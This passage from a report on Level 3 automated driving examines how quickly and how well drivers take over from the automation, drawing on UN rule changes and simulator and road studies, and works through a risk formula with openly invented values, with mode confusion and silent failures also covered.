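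In the spring of 2026, the UN's expert group accepted a change to the readiness check that refers to the driver's gaze towards "the driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the accompanying guidance divides this area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The driver may need to look at only one of these zones or at several, depending on the feature and the traffic.

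Matching the required looks to the situation is more useful than using a single test for every handover. On an empty straight road, a driver could see most of what matters through the windscreen. Before a merge, the driver also needs to check the mirrors. But the maker has to decide which looks to require, and a driver can't see a car approaching from behind by looking at the instrument display. If the system accepts too little, it can record the driver as ready on very weak evidence.

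Under further guidance, the car should continuously show the information the driver needs to take over, for example with coloured lighting or dashboard signals. A British proposal would let an ADSF-1 feature respond to police instructions, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road, by handing over to the fallback driver. This is sensible when the system cannot interpret the instruction, but someone who was watching a film may have to make sense of sirens and hand signals within seconds of looking up.

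Makers will also need to test handovers with people who resemble their customers. The European Commission proposed guidance saying that test users should cover the range of skills and behaviour a maker can reasonably expect, and should not all be engineers. The guidance would encourage makers to explain how they chose the number of participants. However, a separate proposal on testing the fallback response removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing it. Assessors could therefore still argue over whether a small trial had included enough people.

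The new rules keep the fallback's braking figure of 4 m/s² and add a requirement for images covering the seven seconds before and the seven seconds after a recorded event, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). If a crash happens ten seconds after a takeover request, the images will miss the first three seconds of the handover, so investigators would need other records to see what prompted the request.

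GlobalAutoRegs records that the expert group had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature should differ when they stop, so specialists recommended leaving an explanation out of the guidance for now. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their ODD. Under this proposal, having a fallback driver would not justify a worse stopping place for a Level 3 car.

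A car that aims for a safe location may not reach one, and the authorities may not hear about the failure. The rules require makers to report a car that needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and could not. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place, a term the rules do not define, or that comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops in the middle lane and forces three drivers to swerve could therefore count as having completed its fallback successfully.

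## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

In most experiments, drivers take an average of two to four seconds to begin steering or braking after a takeover request, well within the ten seconds that UN rules normally give them. But some drivers take much longer, and those who start quickly often brake or swerve harder than they need to, without checking the lane they are moving into.

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control action, whether or not that action is the right one. Researchers commonly count an action once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

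### Five seconds or seven?

Those thresholds come from an experiment that influenced much of the later research. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the drivers the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task, on a tablet in their hands or in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash in the lane ahead. At that moment the simulator sounded a tone and showed an icon, with five or seven seconds left before impact. Another 17 employees drove the same road manually, without a warning tone.

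| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automated driving | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Peak acceleration here combines braking and swerving, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers taking over from automation reached peak accelerations two to three times as high as those who had been driving all along. Drivers given seven seconds to take over began braking about a second later than those given five, so they spent roughly half of the extra time deciding what to do.

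Only a minority of drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was always empty, so nobody hit anything, but Gold and colleagues thought a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision. With five seconds to take over, some drivers also made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

The experiment shows that drivers perform worse after automation, but it does not establish that seven seconds is enough time to take over safely. The groups were small, with usable data from only five drivers in one of the manual groups, and the difference in peak acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that seven seconds nevertheless became a common choice for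 later experiments.

### What happens without time pressure?

Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 takeover experiments in 2017 and found that drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for the four most common time budgets. On average, drivers took 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds, 2.05 when they had four, 2.69 when they had six and 3.04 when they had seven.

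Eriksson and Stanton also studied non-urgent takeovers. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that drivers in these takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The typical driver took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than under time pressure, depending on the task the request interrupted, according to Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*.

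Drivers who take over this slowly may be able to do it faster. When they have time, they may check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, which is sensible before a motorway exit. But if the car gives only 10 seconds' notice of the exit and the driver takes 20 seconds to take over, the car will already be stopping.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Some of the shortest came from experiments that required an immediate reaction. In one, drivers told to brake when a red stop sign appeared took an average of 0.87 seconds.

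Level 2 systems account for 62 of the 520 averages. Drivers using them took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers at the higher levels were slower because they had more time, faced less urgent situations and were more often busy with something else.

### Does a quick driver understand the road?

Gold and Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers given five seconds to take over first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. This left them less than a second to take in the traffic before they touched the wheel.

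Liang and colleagues cite findings by other researchers that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between takeover situations. If a driver reaches for the wheel equally fast on an empty road and in dense traffic, the movement is probably close to a reflex, so it gives researchers or the car very little information about whether the driver has noticed, for example, a motorcycle alongside.

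*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined the quality of takeovers more closely in an experiment at Delft University of Technology. In a simulator, 57 people aged 18 to 72 travelled in automated mode at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash site, and the driver had to change lanes to get past it. Traffic was set at 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before the request, participants watched a blue box change position on a screen and pressed a button when it matched an earlier position. In the hardest of three versions of this task, they had to remember the box's position two steps before. Every participant drove all nine combinations of traffic level and task version.

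Nobody crashed in any of the nine combinations of traffic density and memory task, so crash counts alone would not have shown any difference between them. Participants drove worse in denser traffic. They braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less satisfied with how they had driven. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

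The type of hazard can matter more than what the driver was doing before the request. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 simulator drivers heard a spoken request to take over for either a pedestrian walking into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. Before the request, they had no other task, were having a conversation or were doing a spoken memory task. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds from their first control action to get clear of the pedestrian, and between eight and nine seconds to get clear of the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed these times.

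Those 15 seconds were counted from when the driver acted, so they are not a takeover time. Stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than steering around a wreck, so the figure also doesn't show that drivers handled the pedestrian badly. Azimi and colleagues call their simulated car "semi-automated", so their results apply to Level 3 only to the extent that Level 3 drivers respond to a spoken request in the same way.

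Wang and Zhou studied what happens after drivers take over in everyday traffic, but only at Level 2. They collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers and selected 6,206 in which the driver took over while keeping to the lane or following another car. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without being asked. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

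The main measure was *time to collision*, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 m behind another and approaching it at 5 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Half of these conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

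The margin could have fallen even if the drivers reacted well, because people take over when a situation is getting worse, and a car needs time to slow down even when the driver brakes well. However, a Level 3 driver who has just put down a book will probably be less prepared than these supervising drivers were. A carmaker therefore has to allow time for the driver to complete the manoeuvre as well as to start braking.

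### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Suppose a maker tests two warnings on 1,000 drivers each. With warning A, everyone takes over in four seconds. With warning B, 980 drivers take two seconds and the other 20 take 15. Warning B's average is much shorter, at 2.26 seconds. But if the car starts to stop after ten seconds, 20 drivers take over late with warning B and none do with warning A.

At that rate, if 100,000 cars each issued one request a week, warning B would lead to about 104,000 late takeovers a year. Most would end in an automated stop rather than a crash, but some of those cars would stop in a live motorway lane.

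Real takeover times follow a similar pattern, with most drivers taking about as long as each other and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also tended to have a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so the average partly indicates how slow the slowest drivers are. But they warn against using their results to choose a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who is asleep.

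Few experiments are large enough to reveal rare late takeovers. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had around 20 participants. A carmaker would need about 3,000 takeovers, none of them late, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is late. This uses the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths per mile.

The usual way of reporting results makes the problem worse. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average. If 19 participants each take three seconds to take over and the twentieth keeps reading until the simulated crash, the published average can still be three seconds.

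### What slows drivers down?

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within individual studies, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. These comparisons are stronger evidence than comparisons between studies, because the simulator and the hazard are usually the same in both conditions.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
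| Task on a handheld device, compared with hands free | 1.33 s slower | Six or more |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower | Four or five |
| Other traffic, compared with none | 0.49 s slower | Four or five |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower | Six or more |
| Older drivers, compared with younger ones | No clear effect | Six |
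| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more |
| Request the driver could anticipate, compared with a surprise | 0.54 s faster | Four or five |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | Four or five for each |

**Handheld tasks.** A handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the takeover, during which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 48 m. Drivers lose much of this time moving their arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. The device's effect shrank to roughly half a second in a typical urgent takeover when Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to control for other differences between studies. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the handheld tablet and the centre console, but their groups were too small to rule one out.

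Mental effort alone has less effect on speed. In the same model, neither listening tasks nor demanding memory tasks significantly changed takeover time. The results from Delft and from Azimi and colleagues fit this pattern, since their participants mainly had to remember things. These tasks differ from real distractions, however, because participants drop a memory task when the experimenter tells them to, while a driver writing an email may want to finish the sentence first.

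**Traffic and age.** Körber and colleagues varied traffic and age in a 2016 experiment, and Liang and colleagues reproduce the results. Young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds, so heavy traffic slowed both groups by about a second and age made almost no difference. But in a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, among drivers who had been reading, older ones took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

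Older people generally react more slowly, so the lack of a consistent age effect is surprising. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by getting less absorbed in other tasks and taking over promptly even when they don't have to. Older volunteers may also be fitter than others their age. The oldest groups in the comparison averaged about 70, so drivers in their eighties are largely untested.

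**Fatigue and sleep.** The evidence is thinnest here, although sleep could produce the slowest takeovers. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their model because many studies did not record it. The 1.19 seconds in the table comes from people who shut their eyes for an experiment, and such people are usually still awake. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that gave drivers five seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

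Many experiments are also too short to make drivers tired. At Delft, each request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving, whereas a Level 3 owner might spend an hour on the motorway before the first request.

### Which countermeasures help?

The simplest countermeasure is a warning that drivers can hear or feel. A driver who is reading may not see an icon, which explains the 1.41-second gain from sound or vibration. Adding further signals saves less time. In 2019, Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of visual signal, sound and vibration on people watching a video. Drivers took an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual signal alone, 2.23 with sound alone and 1.95 with all three together, according to Liang and colleagues. Warnings that indicated the direction of the hazard did not make drivers faster in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared,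 although such warnings might help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

With practice, drivers take over about one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of developing new warnings that may help very little. However, they measured the effect of practice within an experiment, sometimes within a single drive, so we can't infer that an owner who practised at the dealership will still be faster eight months later.

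Carmakers can also restrict handheld tasks. Zhang and colleagues advise against allowing them wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a fixed display as a safer place for films or email.

Giving drivers more time is the most direct remedy for a rushed manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times measured in ten studies from the time budgets those studies recommended. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to take over and had another 6 seconds to deal with the hazard. The recommended budgets ranged from 7 to 15 seconds, partly because some researchers judged takeovers only by safety, while others also considered how comfortable drivers felt.

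Liang and colleagues call the time left after the driver's first action the *takeover buffer*. At Delft, drivers with buffers of five or six seconds felt safest and drove most smoothly. That seems to support predicting how long the driver will need and adding five or six seconds.

The experiment cannot establish this rule, because every driver had exactly seven seconds. A driver could have a six-second buffer only by taking over within one second, so the drivers with the longest buffers were also the fastest. They may have done well because they were skilled or because the situation was easy. The experiment did not test whether a slow driver would do equally well with more time. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues varied the buffer from three to six seconds, and their participants liked four seconds best.

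The Delft participants did want more time. After each takeover they said how many seconds they would have added or removed, and their preferred time budget was close to 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time. For someone who took three seconds, that is about 8.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues used these answers to design an adaptive budget that adds 6.35 seconds for quick drivers and 5.30 for slower ones. Its average error in matching the participants' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget.

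This is a modest gain, and no participant drove with the adaptive budget, since the authors calculated it afterwards. They compared it only with seven seconds, which most participants considered too short. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have done just as well, and the car would not have to predict anything about the driver. The authors also limit the idea to situations the car can detect in advance. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car can't give the driver extra time.

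Too much notice may also cause problems. In a study of two-stage warnings, in which an early alert precedes the takeover request, drivers preferred a seven-second gap between the two. With a nine-second gap, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. They based this curve on the general pattern of earlier findings and have not measured where the peak lies.

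### Would owners do as well on real roads?

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. Participants in a simulator know they are safe and may feel less need to hurry, which could make simulated takeovers slower than real ones. In Zhang and colleagues' model, takeover times did not differ significantly between more and less realistic simulators. This is mildly reassuring, but a crash is harmless in even the most realistic simulator.

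Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look faster than owners would be. Participants have usually just practised, and they know to expect something. At Delft they had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine takeovers in one session. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested in several conditions, so many of the published averages include people who had already done at least one takeover that day. An owner may go weeks without a takeover request and then get one in the rain at the end of a working day.

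These biases affect the measured times in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute times. Holding a phone will almost certainly slow car owners down, as it slows study participants, but the delay on a real motorway may be longer or shorter than 1.33 seconds.

The largest set of takeover times from real cars comes from Favarò and colleagues, who studied 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Favarò and colleagues published their study in 2019, before the UN rules for Level 3 cars took effect, so the drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Their times therefore don't show that owners will take over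 as quickly.

Some researchers have tested takeover requests on tracks and public roads, sometimes with a hidden person driving while the participant believes the car is driving itself. Wang and Zhou describe these studies as small and scripted, so they share some of the simulator's weaknesses. Wang and Zhou's own recordings show ordinary driving, but in cars that the driver had to supervise. Those drivers used or recorded with openpilot, a system that people add to their cars themselves, so they may be more interested in automation than most owners.

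Researchers lack a large set of takeover times from Level 3 car owners who were not expecting a test. Carmakers could provide much of this data from the logs their cars must keep. The logs are too imprecise for comparing quick takeovers, but they would show how often drivers take far longer than ten seconds or never respond, which experiments with 20 volunteers are too small to measure.

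## Why does a fallback driver create problems that other levels do not?

Only a Level 3 design lets a person stop watching the road but still relies on them to take over driving within seconds. Psychologists described the problems with this kind of role long before Level 3 cars were sold, because process plants and aircraft were automated first. Some of these problems are worse at Level 2 than at Level 3.

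### The tasks left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines operators who supervise an automated industrial plant and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers may automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but that designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of operating problems. A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support for doing them.

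A Level 3 car divides the work in the same way. Engineers automate steady motorway driving, which most drivers find easy, and leave the driver to handle crash scenes, unmapped roadworks and burst tyres. Someone driving by hand would have seen the signs and slowed down with the traffic before reaching the roadworks, while the fallback driver may have been watching a film until the car asked them to take over. Bainbridge called it a paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do. A Level 2 driver also has to handle these situations, but is supposed to be following the traffic when they arise.

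*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later rereading of Bainbridge, argues that specialists who study how people work with machines treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Level 3 depends on this flexibility because drivers may have to handle scenes that no engineer foresaw, such as following a police officer's hand signals around a wreck. Poor takeovers may therefore have more to do with how the system is designed to use drivers than with what drivers can do.

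### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge drew on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults.

Researchers have since found the same decline in automated cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task demanding and stressful.

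Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study with 60 drivers. The researchers told them they would not need the wheel or pedals, but should look out for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers got at best about 88% right, and their accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the 40 minutes. These drivers knew what to look for and met enough hazards for researchers to measure the decline. People probably watch less well on a real road, where a car may go for weeks without missing anything.

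Manual driving also becomes tiring, so it matters whether vigilance declines more with automation. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four Level 2 cars on real roads, with the automation on and off, and timed their responses to a detection task. Performance worsened more over time with the automation on. It also differed between the cars, which the researchers attributed to the design of the displays and controls. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) reached a similar conclusion about automation in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*.

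This problem is worse at Level 2, because the design depends on the driver watching the road. A fallback driver doesn't have to watch the road but still has to stay awake. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, which comes from the work of driving, from passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, and they expected Level 3 to replace active fatigue with passive fatigue. A film might keep a driver awake better than an empty road does, but the driver also has to put it aside when the car asks them to take over.

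### Losing track of the traffic

Researchers call a person's grasp of what is happening *situation awareness*. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) uses the usual definition, from the psychologist Mica Endsley, which has three parts: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up may perceive a lorry ahead at once, take another second to understand that it is braking, and only then realise that a car approaching in the next lane will soon fill the gap the driver needs to get past.

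A person taking over from automation needs time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge reported that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She wrote that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimal information. A fallback driver usually has about ten seconds to take over, while the surrounding traffic keeps moving.

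Lost awareness is worse at Level 3, where the driver may start with no knowledge of the traffic, but even at Level 2, looking at the road does not guarantee awareness. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that many participants in research on automation failures failed to avoid pedestrians, and concludes that attention to the road is not enough to produce a timely response. Explicit takeover requests helped because they made drivers look ahead and check the mirrors. Early warnings to start watching and spoken guidance on where to look also helped. A Level 3 car can give all of these if it detects that it needs help.

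### Skill that fades

Experienced plant operators change a process smoothly with a few well-timed actions, whereas beginners overshoot the target and then overcorrect. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who only monitors will gradually start performing like a beginner. Operators who are out of practice also have trouble telling whether an unexpected response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. If a car pulls to the left just after a takeover, its driver may wonder whether a tyre is losing air or whether they turned the wheel too far. Takeovers also call for more skill than usual because they tend to happen when something is wrong.

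*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) lists the loss of manual skill among the risks when drivers become supervisors. The violent manoeuvres in takeover experiments are not evidence of this loss, because the participants had usually driven by hand that week. Most Level 3 owners will also keep driving themselves in towns and on country roads, so their skill should fade slowly. It would fade faster if the operational design domain (ODD) grew to cover most of their driving. Drivers lose practice with the steering and pedals at both Level 2 and Level 3, but at Level 3 they also lose practice at searching for hazards.

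Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. People who learn to drive in automated cars could also lack manual skills. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. A driver could take manual control for part of every journey, but ordinary driving gives no practice in taking over suddenly. She thought people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator, which few car owners have.

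### Which mode is the car in?

*Mode confusion* means that the driver is mistaken about what the car is doing and therefore about what the driver has to do. Many people do not understand the levels. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (Auto Innovators, 2022), a carmakers' group, complained to SAE of "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers about the driver's responsibility at Level 2 compared with Levels 3 to 5.

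The MIT AgeLab surveyed consumers on the SAE levels and on a simpler scheme of its own. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that people were best at telling apart the extremes in both schemes, and therefore suggests just two labels, "driving" and "riding". Level 3 does not fit comfortably under either label, because the person in the seat is riding but may have to drive ten seconds later.

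In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, it is particularly dangerous for the driver to think that Level 3 is on when the car is at Level 2. Suppose the car drives at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 once the traffic speeds up. If the driver misses the change and picks up a book, nobody is watching the road. The opposite mistake only makes the driver watch the road unnecessarily. Most of the harm would therefore occur at Level 2, even though Level 3 gives rise to the confusion.

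AUTOCRYPT explains that the readiness check in the new UN rules is meant to prevent mode confusion. But the check could miss a driver who is looking straight ahead with both hands on the wheel and believes the car is still steering.

### Trust that grows as requests become rarer

A driver who has had no unexpected request to take over for a year has good reason to trust the system but little practice in responding. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She also wrote that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

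According to *Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (2024), it is unclear how often Level 3 cars issue emergency takeover requests, but researchers assume these will become less frequent as sensors reach further and cars exchange data with one another and with road infrastructure. Scheduled requests, such as those before an exit, would then make up a larger share of the total. Drivers would get used to having plenty of time to respond, which would prepare them poorly for an emergency.

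Growing trust in the system becomes dangerous sooner at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times as a safeguard. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to rely on the system between requests to take over, but could gradually start to act like a passenger, with a laptop open and shoes off, and be surprised by the next request.

Makers could try to counter this with practice takeover requests, since people take over faster the second time. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Practice requests don't have to imitate failures, but drivers who have dealt with twenty of them may respond casually to a real request.

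### Is Level 3 the more honest arrangement?

Supporters of Level 3 can cite vigilance research in its defence. Level 2 relies on the driver to keep watching, which people cannot do for long, as the Tempe crash showed even with a trained test driver. At Level 3 the car monitors the driving, and the person only has to respond to an alarm. Bainbridge recommended much the same division of work. She wrote that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm system with sound signals has to do it.

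This is a good argument about vigilance, but it does not address awareness and practice, which suffer more at Level 3 because the driver is free to do something else. It also assumes that the alarm works. Bainbridge then asked who would notice if the alarm system failed, and she expected that the operator would not.

SAE's definition of Level 3 does not guarantee what the car will do if nobody responds to a request to take over. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) argues that the definition is incomplete and that SAE's scale lacks at least one important level. Level 3 accepts that people are limited in how well they can watch the road, so it should also accept that some will not respond to the alarm. The UN rules are more consistent here because they require the car to stop automatically in that case. In an interview with Autonomous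 Vehicle Engineering, the chair of the committee responsible for J3016 called the standard a convention that "could be other than it is", but defended it as comprehensive and coherent.

### When no request comes

In a silent failure, the automated driving system (ADS) does not detect its own error, so it does not alert the driver. A Level 3 driver is not required to be watching the road when this happens.

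Automation can also hide a problem that is getting worse. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system may keep correcting for a fault, so that the operator sees no sign of it until the system can no longer control it. An ADS might steer slightly to the right for several minutes to compensate for a tyre that is losing air on the left. A person holding the wheel would have felt the pull. She advised designing the automation to detect such unusual trends, and wrote that systems "should fail obviously". A tyre-pressure sensor would detect this fault, but engineers can add such checks only for faults they have thought of.

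*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displays could help drivers notice silent failures. In the study, 48 people sat in a moving simulator that appeared to drive itself through a city at Level 2. Each participant met six failures, three with a hazard in plain view, such as roadworks, and three with a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. One group had no special display. A second saw coloured boxes around every object the system had detected, a third saw the car's planned path as a green line, and a fourth saw both. In a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran into the hazard, or both. Half the participants drove by day and half by night.

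Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 simulator events analysed, or about 15%. When they did, they acted on average with only about 1.1 seconds to spare, although the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for around ten seconds. They did worse at night and when hazards were hidden. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, so a "successful" takeover means only that the driver did either in time, and some of these drivers might still have hit the pedestrian.

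The displays did not significantly raise the takeover rate directly. Drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over, and the display of detected objects raised reported awareness, so it may have helped indirectly. The two displays that included the planned path mainly raised trust, by 16 and 21 points where the average rating was 46, but more trust does not help a driver when the system is wrong. Drivers who saw both the detected objects and the planned path reported less awareness than those who saw only the objects, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

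These results warrant caution because only 12 people, none older than 42, used each display, and they rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night, which is lower than by day in its results but higher in its discussion.

The experiment is best read as an optimistic case for Level 3, because the participants had a duty to watch, had practised one silent failure beforehand, and could see the hazard or a clue to it. A driver reading a book would not notice a missing box on the windscreen. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often.

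Suppose a driver watching the road catches 85% of silent failures and a driver absorbed in a film catches none. The maker of a Level 3 system would then have to ensure that it fails silently only about a seventh as often as a Level 2 system for the two to be equally safe in this respect.

### A risk sum for one hour

A simple formula shows how much difference the fallback driver's response makes compared with everything else. Let H be the expected number of harmful events per hour of Level 3 driving:

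H = r[m·f + (1 − m)·b] + u

The values in the table are invented for illustration and do not describe any real car.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Takeover requests per hour | 0.001 (one in 1,000 hours) |
| m | Chance that the driver does not respond | 0.05 |
| f | Chance that the automated stop ends in harm | 0.02 |
| b | Chance that a takeover ends in harm | 0.001 |
| u | Harmful silent failures per hour | 0.000001 |

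The first part, r·m·f, covers unanswered requests and comes to 1.0 harmful event per million hours. Takeovers that go wrong add 0.95 and silent failures add 1.0, for a total of 2.95.

Suppose better warnings halve m, so that only 2.5% of drivers fail to respond. Harm from automated stops falls to 0.5 per million hours. Harm from takeovers rises slightly, to 0.975, because more drivers take over and a few of them crash. Harm from silent failures stays at 1.0. The total falls by only 16%, to about 2.48, even though halving m would be very difficult. If every driver responded every time, the total would still be 2.0.

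Halving the number of requests does more, cutting the total by a third. However, rarer requests could, by Bainbridge's argument, make drivers less ready. The gain would disappear if the share of drivers who fail to respond rose from 5% to about 15%. A short experiment could not show whether that would happen, because an owner who uses this feature for 300 hours a year would get a request less than once every three years.

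The silent-failure rate is hard to measure before release. A maker would need 3 million hours of driving without a harmful silent failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours, by the same arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night would need nearly three and a half years to cover those hours.

The formula also counts a scraped door and a death as one harmful event each. A fuller version would weight events by severity. Silent failures at motorway speed would then probably count for more, since the car may not brake before impact.

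### Fog affects everything at once

The calculation multiplies average probabilities, which is reliable only if they don't rise and fall together. Fog can raise nearly all of them. It shortens the cameras' range, so the car makes more takeover requests. A driver who looks up sees little and may hesitate too long or steer badly. If nobody takes over, the car stops where approaching drivers can't see it until they are close. The weakened sensors are also more likely to miss something without any warning to the driver.

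Suppose that half of all requests come in fog, where 8% of drivers do not respond and 3.5% of automated stops end in harm. In clear weather, the figures are 2% and 0.5%. The averages across all requests are still 5% and 2%, but the total is 3.4 harmful events per million hours instead of 2.95, an increase that would cancel nearly all of the maker's gain from halving m. If takeovers in fog are also three times as likely to end in harm, the total reaches 4.3.

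Engineers call fog a *common cause* because it undermines several safeguards at the same time. Low sun is another, since it can dazzle the road camera, the camera that checks the driver, and the driver. A maker who tests automated stops on a dry track and driver responses in a bright simulator could therefore measure both averages accurately and still underestimate the risk. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes the related point that handovers are harder when the system has lost confidence because of the weather, the road or the traffic. The driver then has to cope with the same conditions while still working out what is going on.

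One remedy is for the car to stop using the feature before conditions become bad. In a working draft on automated shuttles, the European Commission (2021) listed operating conditions that included a minimum range of vision in fog and limits on rainfall, snowfall and brightness. This helps when fog thickens gradually, but a car that runs into a fog bank at 130 km/h has no time for an early takeover request.

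### How a better automated stop leads to Level 4

If the fallback driver never responded, m would be 1 and the formula would give 21 harmful events per million hours. With the driver responding as assumed above, the total is 2.95, so the driver prevents about 18. This benefit is large mostly because the automated stop in this example is 20 times as likely to end in harm as a takeover. The next table shows the results for a better stop, with the other values unchanged.

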